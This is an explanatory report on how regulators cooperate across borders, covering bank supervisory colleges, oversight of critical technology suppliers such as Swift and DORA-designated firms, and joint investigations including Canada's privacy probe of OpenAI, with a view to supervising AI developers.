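Beck argued that colleges before the 2008 financial crisis suited "sunny-day cooperation" but were poorly suited to handling a failing bank. Supervisors all want a healthy bank to stay healthy, but once it may fail, each has reason to protect its own depositors and taxpayers, and may withhold information that would lead another country to act first. Agreements to share information were usually not legally binding, so a supervisor could ignore them without penalty. Colleges also consisted mainly of supervisors, although finance ministries would decide whether to rescue the bank.

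The economists' statistics can't show how supervisors would behave when one large bank was collapsing and somebody had to cover the losses. They found no sign that cooperation became less effective during the global financial crisis, but their test covered only the smaller banks and measured how risky they were on average.

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had its holding company in Luxembourg, its main banking subsidiaries in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its managers in London. For years, different firms audited different parts of it. In the late 1980s, supervisors from several countries, including Britain, Luxembourg, Spain and Switzerland, formed a college for the bank. Regulators closed it in July 1991 after auditors reported massive fraud.

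The first problem at BCCI was that its supervisors relied on accounts the bank had falsified. The lack of a real lead regulator made this worse. Luxembourg's small authority was formally responsible for the group, although nearly all of the business was elsewhere. The Bank of England was better placed to lead but did not treat the whole group as its responsibility. Better information might not have been enough. Auditors told the Bank of England about false transactions in 1990, but it supported a rescue by shareholders in Abu Dhabi instead of closing BCCI. Lord Justice Bingham's official inquiry later criticised the Bank of England for not pursuing the truth hard enough.

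In 1992 the Basel Committee responded with minimum standards, which said that a capable home authority should supervise every international bank as a whole. EU law later required banks to have their head office in the country where they are registered, which makes it harder for a bank to register in one country and be run from another.

Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch bank, ran short of money in September 2008 after helping to buy the Dutch bank ABN AMRO when prices were at their peak. Belgian and Dutch supervisors had long worked together and shared information about Fortis. On 28 September the governments of Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to invest €11.2 billion, each in the part of the bank in its own country. The rescue ended on 3 October, when the Dutch state bought the Dutch operations for €16.8 billion, and Belgium and the Netherlands were left disputing how they had divided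 the bank.

Conflicting incentives hindered cooperation at Fortis. The supervisors had much of the same information but disagreed about how serious and urgent the problem was, and each government wanted to protect its own part of the bank. Beck describes a model by the economist Xavier Freixas that predicts this kind of trouble when countries negotiate over who pays only after a bank is in difficulty. Each country has reason to understate its share of the problem, so together they offer too little. Other economists have therefore proposed that governments agree in advance on how to split the cost, but a college of supervisors has no power to make that agreement for them.

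The three largest Icelandic banks failed in October 2008, when their combined assets were about ten times Iceland's yearly output. One of them, Landsbanki, had collected savings in Britain and the Netherlands through branches under the name Icesave. Because these were branches, Iceland's supervisor was mainly responsible for checking that the bank was sound. When the bank collapsed, Britain froze its assets under an anti-terrorism law, and the British and Dutch governments paid the savers, then demanded the money back from Iceland.

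Beck and colleagues suggest that, long before the crisis, Iceland's supervisors had too little reason to control the banks' risks, because other countries would bear much of the damage. This fits earlier research, which Beck summarises, showing that supervisors intervene later when more of a bank's assets and deposits are foreign. The British and Dutch supervisors also had limited powers over the Icelandic banks' local branches. Iceland was too small to rescue banks of that size, so even a supervisor with the right incentives would have had to stop their growth years earlier.

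Credit Suisse failed in March 2023, after the post-2008 reforms. For banks of its importance, supervisors and other authorities now plan for failure in "crisis management groups", which are separate from the colleges. The Basel Committee acknowledges that it isn't always clear when responsibility should pass from the college to the crisis group. The Swiss authorities had prepared with their foreign counterparts for a formal rescue procedure, but when customers withdrew their money, the authorities instead arranged over a weekend for the rival bank UBS to buy Credit Suisse, with help from the state and the central bank.

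The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, had plenty of information about Credit Suisse. Between 2018 and 2022 it carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank and listed 382 points that needed action. FINMA mainly blamed the bank's managers and its own weak powers. It asked for the power to impose fines, which it lacked, and for rules making individual managers responsible for specific tasks.

FINMA's account is plausible but self-serving, because the alternative is that it used its powers poorly. In 2024 a Swiss parliamentary inquiry criticised it for easing the bank's capital requirements years before the collapse. The failure was therefore due to a lack of authority, and partly to FINMA's reluctance to use the authority it had. Foreign supervisors could press FINMA to be stricter and could restrict the bank's operations in their own countries, but they could not order the Swiss parent company to raise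 more capital or replace its managers.

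## How do regulators share oversight of a single critical supplier?

Credit Suisse's foreign supervisors each had a local part of the bank to protect. Supervisors are in a weaker position when thousands of banks rely on one outside company for the same service. That company may not be a bank, and a fault at its headquarters can affect every customer at once. Financial regulators have built several schemes to oversee such suppliers, and European officials now expect one of them to cover AI developers.

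### Swift and CLS

Swift, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries the messages that banks send each other to order payments, but it doesn't hold or move the money. More than 11,000 institutions use it, and international payments would slow badly without it. The central banks of the Group of Ten, which has eleven members, all large economies, formalised their joint oversight of Swift in 1997, according to the Belgian finance association Financial Forum.

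The National Bank of Belgium leads the oversight of Swift because Swift has its headquarters in Belgium. A technical group does the fieldwork, a second group sets strategy and makes decisions, and a third passes the overseers' conclusions to Swift (National Bank of Belgium, 2024). In 2012 the overseers added a forum to share information with a wider group of central banks, according to Swift. The overseers judge Swift against five published expectations, which cover risk management, information security, reliability, technology planning and communication with users.

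Swift's overseers have relied mainly on persuasion. Swift is neither a bank nor a payment system, so the laws for those businesses gave the overseers no power to fine it or order changes. The Belgian central bank instead signed a protocol with Swift and separate agreements with the other central banks. Swift still had good reason to cooperate, because the overseers have influence over many of the banks that own and use it. The National Bank of Belgium's *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services Report* (2024) says that the bank was reviewing the framework, so the legal basis may have changed since.

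CLS, a bank that settles currency trades, has a firmer legal basis. It exists to prevent losses like those from Herstatt's failure, when other banks had paid in German marks and never received their dollars. CLS holds both sides' payments and releases each only if the other has arrived. It opened in 2002 and settles 18 currencies.

The Federal Reserve has two roles at CLS. It chartered CLS under the Federal Reserve Act and supervises it as a bank, including through on-site examinations, according to the archived page *Oversight of Key Financial Market Infrastructures*. It also leads a committee of central banks under a written agreement, the Federal Reserve's *Protocol for the Cooperative Oversight Arrangement of CLS* (2015). The committee has 23 members (CLS, *Oversight Committee*). It has more members than CLS settles currencies because five national central banks from the euro area sit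 alongside the European Central Bank.

The protocol aims to spare CLS repeated requests and the central banks repeated work. It doesn't give the Bank of Japan, for example, any power to command an American bank. When CLS wanted to settle new kinds of payment in 2007, the Federal Reserve gave the approval. But the other central banks have one strong source of leverage. International principles for this kind of oversight recognise that a central bank can discourage its own banks from using a settlement system if it loses confidence in that system.

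There is little evidence on how much either arrangement has improved safety. CLS kept settling trades when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, but that may be due more to the system's design than to its overseers. Swift's worst public episode came in February 2016, when thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank, used its Swift connection to order payments of almost $1 billion, and got away with $81 million. The thieves exploited the bank's weak security, not a failure in Swift's own network, and Swift did not make a set of security controls mandatory for its users until afterwards. A statistical study like Beck and colleagues' work on bank supervisors would be hard to repeat here, because there is only one Swift and no similar company without overseers to compare it with.

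### DORA, step by step

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, provides a legal basis for overseeing technology suppliers to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies. Three EU agencies run the scheme: the EBA for banking, EIOPA for insurance and pensions, and ESMA for securities markets.

The agencies first designate the critical suppliers. Every financial company in the EU must keep a register of its technology contracts, and the agencies use those registers to see which companies depend on which suppliers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They then work with national supervisors to assess which suppliers are critical. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) lists the law's four criteria: the damage a large failure would do to financial services, the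 importance of the companies that rely on the supplier, whether they rely on it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. A supplier can contest the assessment before it becomes final, and one that the agencies have left out can ask to be designated.

Each designated supplier gets a lead overseer, the agency whose sector holds the most assets among the supplier's customers. If OpenAI served EU banks with combined assets of €10 trillion, insurers with €3 trillion and investment funds with €2 trillion, the European Banking Authority would lead. A supplier from outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within a year of designation, or EU financial companies may no longer use it.

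The lead overseer works through a joint examination team with staff from the three agencies and from the national authorities that supervise the supplier's customers. An official from the lead agency coordinates the team. The cybersecurity authority and one other authority from the supplier's home country can also send staff. The team can demand documents from the supplier, question its staff and inspect its premises. It assesses whether the supplier manages its risks well enough to keep its services to financial companies running, according to JD Supra's *ESAs Publish List of Critical ICT Third Party Service Providers*.

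The lead overseer issues recommendations within three months of finishing an inspection. These can cover security, contract terms or the supplier's own subcontractors. The supplier then has 60 days to say it will follow them or explain why not.

Under DORA, a supplier that obstructs the inspection faces a penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it fails to comply, for at most six months. For a developer with $10 billion in yearly turnover, the most it could pay is about $274,000 a day, or $50 million over six months, which is a sixth of the maximum fine under the AI Act. The DORA penalty applies only to withholding information, resisting an inspection or failing to report on what the supplier has done, so a supplier can't be fined for rejecting the recommendation.

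If the supplier rejects it, the lead overseer can name the company publicly, and the matter passes to the supervisors of its customers. These supervisors tell banks and insurers about the risk and check that the firms are dealing with it. As a last resort, a supervisor can order a bank to suspend its use of the service or end the contract. By law, supervisors must first consider whether doing so would itself disrupt the bank.

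That caution exposes a weakness in the design. The agencies designate suppliers partly because they are hard to replace, which also makes them the hardest for a supervisor to cut off. Both the supervisor and Amazon know that a bank running its accounts on Amazon's cloud might need years to move them.

Oversight is also limited outside the EU, where DORA allows inspections only if the supplier consents and the local authority doesn't object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported that control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. This matters because a fault in one country can disrupt services in others. In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted services around the world, including those of several British banks.

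DORA has a very short record. The first designations date from November 2025, and press accounts of a conference on the scheme in Paris on 2 December 2026 mention no inspection findings. The scheme's first annual report attributed a third of technology failures to outside suppliers (Walker 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). This figure indicates the size of the problem and provides a baseline for later years, but doesn't yet show whether oversight reduces these failures.

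### The American and British versions

American regulators have examined banks' technology suppliers for decades. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets them inspect a service that a bank buys as if the bank performed it itself. Three federal agencies supervise banks, and for the largest suppliers they send one joint team under a lead agency. The team writes a single report and rates the supplier from 1 (best) to 5. Client banks can read the main part of the report, so a supplier with a poor rating can lose business.

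One leaked case suggests these examinations can uncover what a company leaves out. In 2011 thieves broke into FIS, which processes payments for banks, and stole about $13 million through prepaid cards. The journalist Brian Krebs reported in 2013 that regulators had since examined FIS and warned its client banks that the break-in was much more serious than the company had disclosed. They also found that basic weaknesses remained more than a year later, despite the earlier scrutiny. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell how typical this case was.

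The American system also has a gap. The federal regulator of credit unions, which are member-owned lenders, had a similar but temporary power that expired at the end of 2001. After that, it could examine a supplier only with the supplier's consent, even if the supplier also served banks.

Under Britain's newer regime, the Treasury designates "critical third parties", and the Bank of England, its banking supervision arm (the Prudential Regulation Authority) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversee them together. These regulators can make binding rules for the suppliers (HM Treasury, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*), whereas the EU's lead overseer can only make recommendations. The British regulators can also require incident reports, self-assessments, tests of how a supplier would cope with a crisis, and reviews by outside experts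 (Thomas, 2026, *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*). They cannot fine a supplier, but they can censure it or stop it from serving financial companies.

Britain took about nine years to move from monitoring the risk to overseeing suppliers. A Bank of England committee began monitoring it in 2017 and concluded in 2021 that regulators needed more direct oversight of suppliers (HM Treasury, 2024). Parliament passed the law in 2023, and oversight of the first four suppliers began on 13 July 2026. The regulators plan to evaluate how well the oversight works (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026), but a few months of it is too little to judge by.

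Regulators have yet to decide who pays for overseeing critical suppliers. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reported that a consultation on fees runs until January 2027. In an earlier consultation, suppliers wanted to limit compliance costs, while the financial companies that buy from them wanted more information and accountability.

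### Which companies are on the lists

By early December 2026, neither the EU nor Britain had designated a dedicated AI developer as a critical supplier. The EU list dates from November 2025 and has 19 companies. Britain added five companies to its list in November 2026 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*), bringing its total to nine.

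| Main business | EU list | British list |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and business software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
| IT services | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT Data, Tata Consultancy Services | None |
| Data centres and telecoms | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Digital Realty, Equinix, Orange | None |
| Financial data and software | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 |
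| Dedicated AI developers | None | None |

Google is a partial exception, since it trains the Gemini models and its cloud business is on both lists. Some of OpenAI's models also reach banks through Microsoft's cloud. But the oversight covers the services these companies provide to financial firms, so it would not give a British or EU financial regulator a general right to examine how Google trains Gemini. American regulators don't normally publish the names of the suppliers they examine, so an examination of an AI developer might not become public.

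Five companies are on both lists, so their oversight could be duplicated. The British and EU authorities signed an agreement in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing such suppliers. Bloomberg's European director said in Wraight's paper that a "coherent global approach will be key".

Regulators seem likely to designate an AI developer in time. At the Paris conference, officials indicated that dedicated developers would probably meet DORA's criteria in future but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, DORA's joint oversight director, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. They may hope that banks will buy more readily from a supplier that regulators inspect. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026) notes that the British Parliament's Treasury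 Committee had already urged the government to designate major AI and cloud providers.

Financial companies' growing use of bought-in AI strengthens the case. In *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, Wraight (2026) reports that a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of high-materiality systems, those that matter most to a company's business. The figure covers all outside suppliers, so it doesn't show how much British finance depends on OpenAI.

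### How well this would suit OpenAI

The basic structure suits frontier AI well because many organisations depend on a few developers, and it would be wasteful for each country's bank supervisor to inspect OpenAI separately. A joint examination team also collects its own evidence as a single team, which most supervisory colleges do not do.

The subject matter is a much poorer fit because these schemes cover operational resilience, meaning a supplier's ability to keep a service secure and running. A DORA overseer would have reason to investigate if ChatGPT's models went offline and a hundred banks lost their fraud checks, but not if a chatbot encouraged a teenager to harm himself. The escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face falls in between. An overseer could ask whether the same weak security threatened banks, but the damage to Hugging Face would be outside its remit.

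Overseers with a narrow remit can know about a problem and not act on it, as happened with Swift. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury secretly obtained Swift's records of international payments to trace terrorist funds. In 2002, Swift told the central banks that oversee it. They considered the matter outside their remit and kept it confidential, and Europe's privacy regulators learned of it from the press in 2006. Belgium's privacy authority then found that Swift had broken national law, though it closed the case two years later, satisfied with the company's conduct. A bank regulator that found a privacy or safety problem while inspecting OpenAI could likewise consider it outside its remit and keep it confidential.

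DORA's criteria could also pick out the wrong developers. They measure how much finance depends on a supplier, which has little to do with how dangerous its models are. A developer with the world's most capable model but few bank customers would not qualify. Banks may also find it easier to switch between AI models than between clouds. That would weaken the case for designation, but it would make a supervisor's threat to cut off the supplier more believable.

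That threat works only through customers the regulator supervises. If OpenAI ignored a recommendation, national supervisors could order banks and insurers to stop using its models, and OpenAI might lose some valuable contracts. But the supervisors could not order schools, hospitals and private users to stop using the same models.

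## How do joint investigations work, and what do they achieve?

Regulators with narrow remits can combine them in a joint investigation. They establish the facts together, and each then applies its own law. Each authority usually opens its own legal case. They agree on the questions, gather the evidence and send the company their provisional findings. After considering its reply, they publish their conclusions, which may differ, and check whether the company keeps its promises. Four Canadian privacy offices completed all these stages in their investigation of OpenAI between 2023 and 2026.

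### The Canadian investigation of OpenAI

In April 2023, Canada's federal privacy office opened an investigation after someone complained that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed their personal information without consent. A month later it closed that complaint and started a broader case with the privacy offices of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. Legally there were four investigations, each under a different statute, but the offices ran them as one. According to their final report, *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (OIPC Alberta, 2026), they wanted to pool their expertise and avoid duplicating work for themselves and OpenAI.

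The offices limited the case to ChatGPT and the two models that powered it at the time, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They examined whether OpenAI had an appropriate purpose and valid consent for using personal information, and a proper policy for deleting it. They also looked at how open the company was about its training data, how accurate ChatGPT was about individuals, whether people could see and correct what OpenAI held about them, and whether the company took responsibility for following the law.

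Much of the evidence came from OpenAI, whose lawyers sent long written submissions. The investigators also interviewed employees at the company's headquarters in San Francisco, online, and at the federal office near Ottawa. Between November 2023 and May 2024, they tested ChatGPT as ordinary users in the federal office's laboratory. They created accounts, recorded how often ChatGPT warned users about errors, tried the tool for exporting personal data, and checked whom the models treated as a public figure.

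The offices then sent OpenAI a preliminary report with their reasoning and recommendations. OpenAI's reply is dated 2 September 2025. The two sides met several times to discuss what the company would change, and the offices published the final report on 6 May 2026.

All four offices concluded that OpenAI had broken the law when it trained the two models. OpenAI said that more than 99% of the text used in the first stage of training came from publicly accessible websites. These included social media and discussion forums, where people write about their health, their politics and their children. The offices found that OpenAI had collected far more than it needed, and that people could not have expected this use of their information because hardly anyone had heard of it. They also found that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without checking how accurate it was about individuals and without finishing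 a policy on deleting personal information. OpenAI disagreed and said it complied with the laws in most respects.

### Why the conclusions differed

The offices agreed about the past but not about whether OpenAI's changes had solved the problem.

| Office | Conclusion on the complaint | Can it issue orders? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | Well-founded and conditionally resolved | No, only recommendations |
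| British Columbia | Well-founded and unresolved | Yes |
| Alberta | Well-founded and unresolved | Yes |
| Quebec | Conditionally resolved on purposes, individual rights and accountability; unresolved on consent and retention; no finding on openness or accuracy | Yes |

"Well-founded" means that the office found a breach. "Conditionally resolved" means that it will accept the company's remedies if the company delivers them.

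Most of the disagreement was about consent. Federal law recognises "implied consent", which a company can sometimes rely on if people would reasonably expect what it does and the information isn't sensitive. The federal office found that OpenAI lacked even implied consent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It accepted that OpenAI could rely on implied consent for future models, partly because a new filter masks names, phone numbers and other identifying details before training. It also reasoned that many more people now know roughly how companies train AI models.

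The statutes in British Columbia and Alberta are stricter than the federal act about implied consent. Suppose a woman in Vancouver described her job on a public forum in 2015. Under British Columbia's act, OpenAI could treat her as having consented if she had voluntarily given it the information for an obvious purpose, or if it had notified her and let her refuse. But she gave the information to the forum and OpenAI never contacted her, and a better filter wouldn't change either fact. If she lived in Ontario, where the federal act applies, the federal office could accept that she had implicitly consented to future training if OpenAI's safeguards worked.

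British Columbia and Alberta therefore concluded that OpenAI "has not obtained, and cannot obtain" consent for the data it scraped. OIPC Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026) repeats this position. Both provinces declined to rule on newer models they had not examined. BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say* noted that it was unclear what OpenAI would have to do to resolve the provinces' complaints.

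Quebec's law also led to a different result on how long OpenAI can keep data. OpenAI stores retired training datasets in a restricted archive so it can later show that its research was valid. The federal office accepted this for lawfully collected data, on conditions such as keeping the archive out of model development. Quebec requires companies to destroy or anonymise personal information once it has served the purpose they collected it for, and OpenAI hadn't specifically told users about the archive. Quebec also wanted ChatGPT's default settings to exclude users' conversations from training.

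Earlier joint investigations had helped the privacy commissioners' offices develop common interpretations, which makes it easier for companies to comply. But in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, the legal scholar Scassa (2026) wrote that "the wheels start to wobble on the joint investigation bus". She also thinks the federal office stretched implied consent to cover what EU law treats as "legitimate interests", a ground that lets companies use some personal data without consent if they protect people in other ways. She mainly criticizes Canada's outdated law, and she sees real value in a negotiated solution.

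The split is inconvenient for OpenAI but better than forced agreement. If all four offices had needed to agree, the provinces might have had to read their statutes as loosely as the federal office read its own, or the federal office might have had to give up its settlement. Because the offices shared the facts, anyone can see that they disagree because their laws differ, and legislatures can change those laws.

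### What OpenAI promised

While the investigation was still under way, OpenAI introduced the filter, finished a retention policy and added web search to ChatGPT, which lets users check its sources. It also retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026).

The further commitments had deadlines. On the day of publication, OpenAI was to post an explanation of its privacy practices for Canadians. Within three months, by 6 August, it was to describe its training sources more fully and warn people who use ChatGPT without an account that it may review their chats and use them for training. Within six months, by 6 November, it was to do the following:

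- make exported personal data easier to read, and tell users how to challenge it
- confirm to the offices that strong controls keep retired datasets out of model development
- test a safeguard that makes its models refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' minor relatives, unless those relatives are public figures themselves

OpenAI must also send the offices evidence of its progress every quarter until it has met every commitment.

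These promises are weaker than the offices' original recommendations. The offices had asked OpenAI to stop collecting training data from sources with a lot of personal information, such as social media and forums. They had also asked it to make its models unlearn information it had collected without consent, or to show why that was impossible. OpenAI said unlearning was not currently feasible, and it did not commit to stop collecting data from forums. The federal office decided the package met the intention of its recommendations, even where the details differed.

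The federal office cannot order a company to do anything, so it had little choice but to negotiate. The provincial offices can order companies to act, but they too made recommendations and agreed to monitor OpenAI's progress. Quebec's office said it would consider how OpenAI responded when deciding whether to investigate further or issue orders.

### OpenAI's challenge to the offices' authority

OpenAI also disputed the offices' right to investigate. It argued that Canadian law couldn't cover what it did before releasing ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, because until then it had no office or staff in the country. The offices replied that OpenAI had used Canadians' personal information to build ChatGPT and still kept that data for training. OpenAI also argued that the laws don't apply to answers ChatGPT writes for someone's personal use. The offices replied that the exemption for personal use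 protects private individuals, not a company selling a service.

Another of OpenAI's objections applied only to British Columbia. The province's act doesn't apply where the federal act does, so OpenAI argued that the provincial and federal offices could not both have authority over the case. The offices pointed to a federal order that exempts organisations from the federal act for what they do within the province. A company that operates across Canada can therefore answer to both offices for different parts of its work. British Columbia's Court of Appeal had recently confirmed the provincial office's authority in a joint case against Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, though Clearview was seeking to appeal to Canada's Supreme Court. If OpenAI's argument had succeeded, the case would have lost the British Columbia office, which can issue orders, unlike the federal office.

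In June 2026, a month after the joint report, British Columbia's privacy office opened a separate investigation of OpenAI. It did so after the company failed to comply with a request for its policies and for details of ChatGPT's interactions with a shooter who had killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge that February. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after worrying behaviour but had not told the police, according to Noovo Info's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). In September, the office ordered OpenAI to produce the information. By late October, the company had asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, according to Brandon Sun's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

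An office that takes part in a joint investigation can still act alone later, and the company can still resist. A court case over one office's demand for documents could also delay the other offices, unless they have agreed not to wait.

### Was the joint investigation worth three years?

The joint investigation avoided a good deal of duplication because OpenAI's staff answered one team's questions and one laboratory did the testing. How much it avoided is uncertain, since nobody ran four separate inquiries for comparison. OpenAI also still had to argue about four statutes. For example, it told Quebec's office that its training data fell under an exemption for journalistic, historical and genealogical material. The office accepted that the exemption might cover some licensed news articles, but not everything on the web.

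The investigation's biggest weakness was its slowness. Canada's federal privacy act requires the commissioner to report within a year of opening a case, and this one took three. The laboratory tests were finished by May 2024, within about a year, but OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 two months later. It had retired both models by the time it replied to the preliminary report, and the offices took another eight months to publish. By then, Canadians were using newer models that the offices had not tested.

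It isn't clear how much of the delay came from working jointly. The federal commissioner took only about five months to investigate sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*), but that case was much narrower. The ChatGPT case raised seven issues under four laws, some of which nobody had applied to a language model before, so a single office might also have needed years.

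OpenAI changed a lot during those three years. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada*, the federal commissioner, Dufresne (2026), said the company's measures would significantly limit the personal information used to train new models. If OpenAI uses the same filtered data for the models it offers abroad, people outside Canada benefit as well. The company would surely have retired its old models anyway, but the investigation probably contributed to the retention policy, which was unfinished when the offices first asked about it.

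The evidence for the filter is weaker because it comes from OpenAI's own evaluations, which indicated that the filter usually recognised personal information correctly. The offices also couldn't verify OpenAI's statement that licensed datasets made up less than 1% of the first-stage training data. On both points, all four offices relied on OpenAI's account.

### 23andMe: one set of facts, one fine

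In 2023 a hacker used passwords stolen from other websites to break into accounts at 23andMe, an American genetic testing company. The breach affected almost seven million customers. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) announced a joint investigation in June 2024 and presented their findings a year later. According to the OPC's background note (2025), they mainly examined whether 23andMe had protected the data properly and whether it had adequately notified its customers and the two regulators.

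The ICO and its Canadian counterpart both found that 23andMe had failed to take basic precautions. The ICO fined the company £2.31 million over a breach that exposed the information of 155,592 UK residents (ICO, *23andMe fined £2.31 million for failing to protect UK users’ genetic data*, 2025). The joint investigation gave the Canadian office the same facts but did not add to its legal powers. Canada could not impose a similar penalty, CP24 (2025) reported, although about twice as many Canadians were affected.

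Timing mattered here too, because 23andMe was already in bankruptcy proceedings in the United States when the ICO proposed a fine in March 2025. The proposed fine was £4.59 million, about twice the final amount, and the ICO let the company argue that it couldn't afford it, according to Digital Policy Alert. The two regulators wrote to the official overseeing the bankruptcy to explain the legal limits on using the genetic data. IAPP reported that the Canadian office also planned to send the joint report to whoever bought the data, so that the new owner would know its obligations.

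The case took a third as long as the one against OpenAI. It concerned a single attack that was already over, and the regulators could agree on what counted as good security. An investigation of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face might resemble this case more than it resembles the inquiry into how the company trains its models.

### Airbus: dividing the work and the penalties

The Airbus case involved criminal prosecutors, who had far more leverage. Britain's export credit agency had questioned Airbus about its anti-bribery controls, and in April 2016 both reported concerns to the UK's Serious Fraud Office. The office opened a criminal investigation in July. At the end of January 2017 it formed a joint investigation team with France's financial prosecutor, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Airbus Agrees Record Breaking Settlement to Avoid Prosecution* (2020).

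The team reviewed more than 1,750 agents and other business partners that Airbus had used around the world. It concentrated on about 110 that had raised suspicion, which the British and French prosecutors divided between them (Cleary Gottlieb, 2020). The British case covered Ghana, Indonesia, Malaysia, Sri Lanka and Taiwan. The French case covered eight countries and territories, including China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, and overlapped with the British case on Taiwan.

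The joint team also overcame France's 1968 "blocking statute", which restricts companies from sending certain information to foreign authorities. Willkie (2020) explains that the British prosecutors set up the team partly for this reason. American prosecutors weren't members and ran a parallel investigation for about two years, according to Linklaters. They focused their bribery investigation on state-owned airlines in China.

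All three countries settled with Airbus on the same day in January 2020. The company agreed to pay about €3.6 billion. Of that, €2.083 billion went to France, €984 million to Britain, and €535 million to the US Justice and State Departments, according to Wings Magazine. The American share also covered breaches of arms export rules.

The American and French cases both covered bribery in China, so Airbus might have paid twice for the same conduct. Wintermyer (2020) reports that the Justice Department set its bribery penalty at about $2.1 billion but agreed to count nearly $1.8 billion of the payments to France towards it. That left about $300 million to pay in the United States. Prosecutors can agree on such credits even where the rules against double punishment don't require them.

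Airbus had strong reasons to cooperate, because the settlements spared it a prosecution and cooperating reduced the fines. It gave the British prosecutors evidence they might not have found otherwise, according to Boies Schiller Flexner (2020). OpenAI had less to fear from Canada's privacy offices, so the offices could not count on the same openness.

### What a joint investigation needs

The three cases used different methods and took different amounts of time.

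| Case | Evidence | Duration | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Four offices worked as one team | 3 years | None |
| 23andMe | Two regulators investigated together | 1 year | £2.31 million, to the UK only |
| Airbus | Britain and France divided the work; the US ran a parallel case | 3.5 years | About €3.6 billion, divided among three countries |

In each case, at least two of the authorities had a common plan for the evidence. Dividing the work suited the Airbus investigation, because prosecutors could investigate an agent in Malaysia separately from one in Russia. It would suit an investigation of a frontier developer less well, because every privacy regulator has an interest in the same training data. One team could question the engineers for all the regulators, while each regulator studied the effects on its own residents. The regulators would also need an information gateway,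 a legal provision that lets one authority pass confidential information to another. They should settle this before they collect evidence, because otherwise the company can delay the work by challenging each transfer.

An evidence plan for AI should also include new tests when the company releases new models. The Canadian offices could have tested the filter themselves before the federal office accepted it as part of the solution. That would have taken longer, but the result would have depended less on OpenAI's own evaluations.

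Each authority should then reach its own legal conclusion, so that a regulator with a strict law does not have to weaken its findings to secure agreement. Where conclusions differ, the regulators could make clear what the company must do by publishing one list of changes that would satisfy all of them and naming the law behind any demand that only one of them makes. The Canadian report does part of this by listing joint recommendations and Quebec's additions, but it leaves the position of newer models in British Columbia and Alberta uncertain.

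The regulators also need an agreed timetable, with dates for the preliminary report, the company's reply and the final conclusions. If a court case delays one of them, the others should be free to publish. They could also release findings on each issue as they finish it. The Canadian offices had completed their tests of ChatGPT's warnings about errors by May 2024, so they could have published on accuracy long before they settled the harder question of consent.

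Unequal powers are the hardest problem to fix, because only legislatures can change them. When one regulator can fine and another can't, a company has less reason to satisfy the one that can't, even if it harmed more people in that regulator's country. Britain, France and the United States could each take Airbus to court, so the company had to settle with all three. OpenAI got its most favourable result from the only Canadian office that cannot issue orders. The wording of the consent laws explains most of this result, but an office that can only recommend also has more reason to accept what the company offers.

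## How do enforcement networks decide who acts?

An enforcement network is permanent, and its rules set out in advance which authority takes a case and what happens if the others disagree. Members of a joint investigation have to agree on terms each time, usually for a single case. The EU's privacy authorities leave most large cases to the authority in the country where a company has its main office. Its competition authorities look for whichever of them is best placed to act. American states mostly organise themselves, and any of them can act alone.

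### The EU's one-stop shop for privacy

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cases that affect people in several EU countries. It investigates, drafts a decision and sends the draft to the authorities in the other affected countries. They have four weeks to object, with reasons. If nobody objects, the draft binds them all.

A lead authority that rejects an objection must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together. The Board's *Binding decision 1/2021* (2021) describes the timetable. The Board has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, and its chair can add a second month if the case is complex. If the Board still can't agree, a simple majority is enough in the following two weeks. The lead authority must then issue a final decision that follows the Board's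 ruling, normally within a month.

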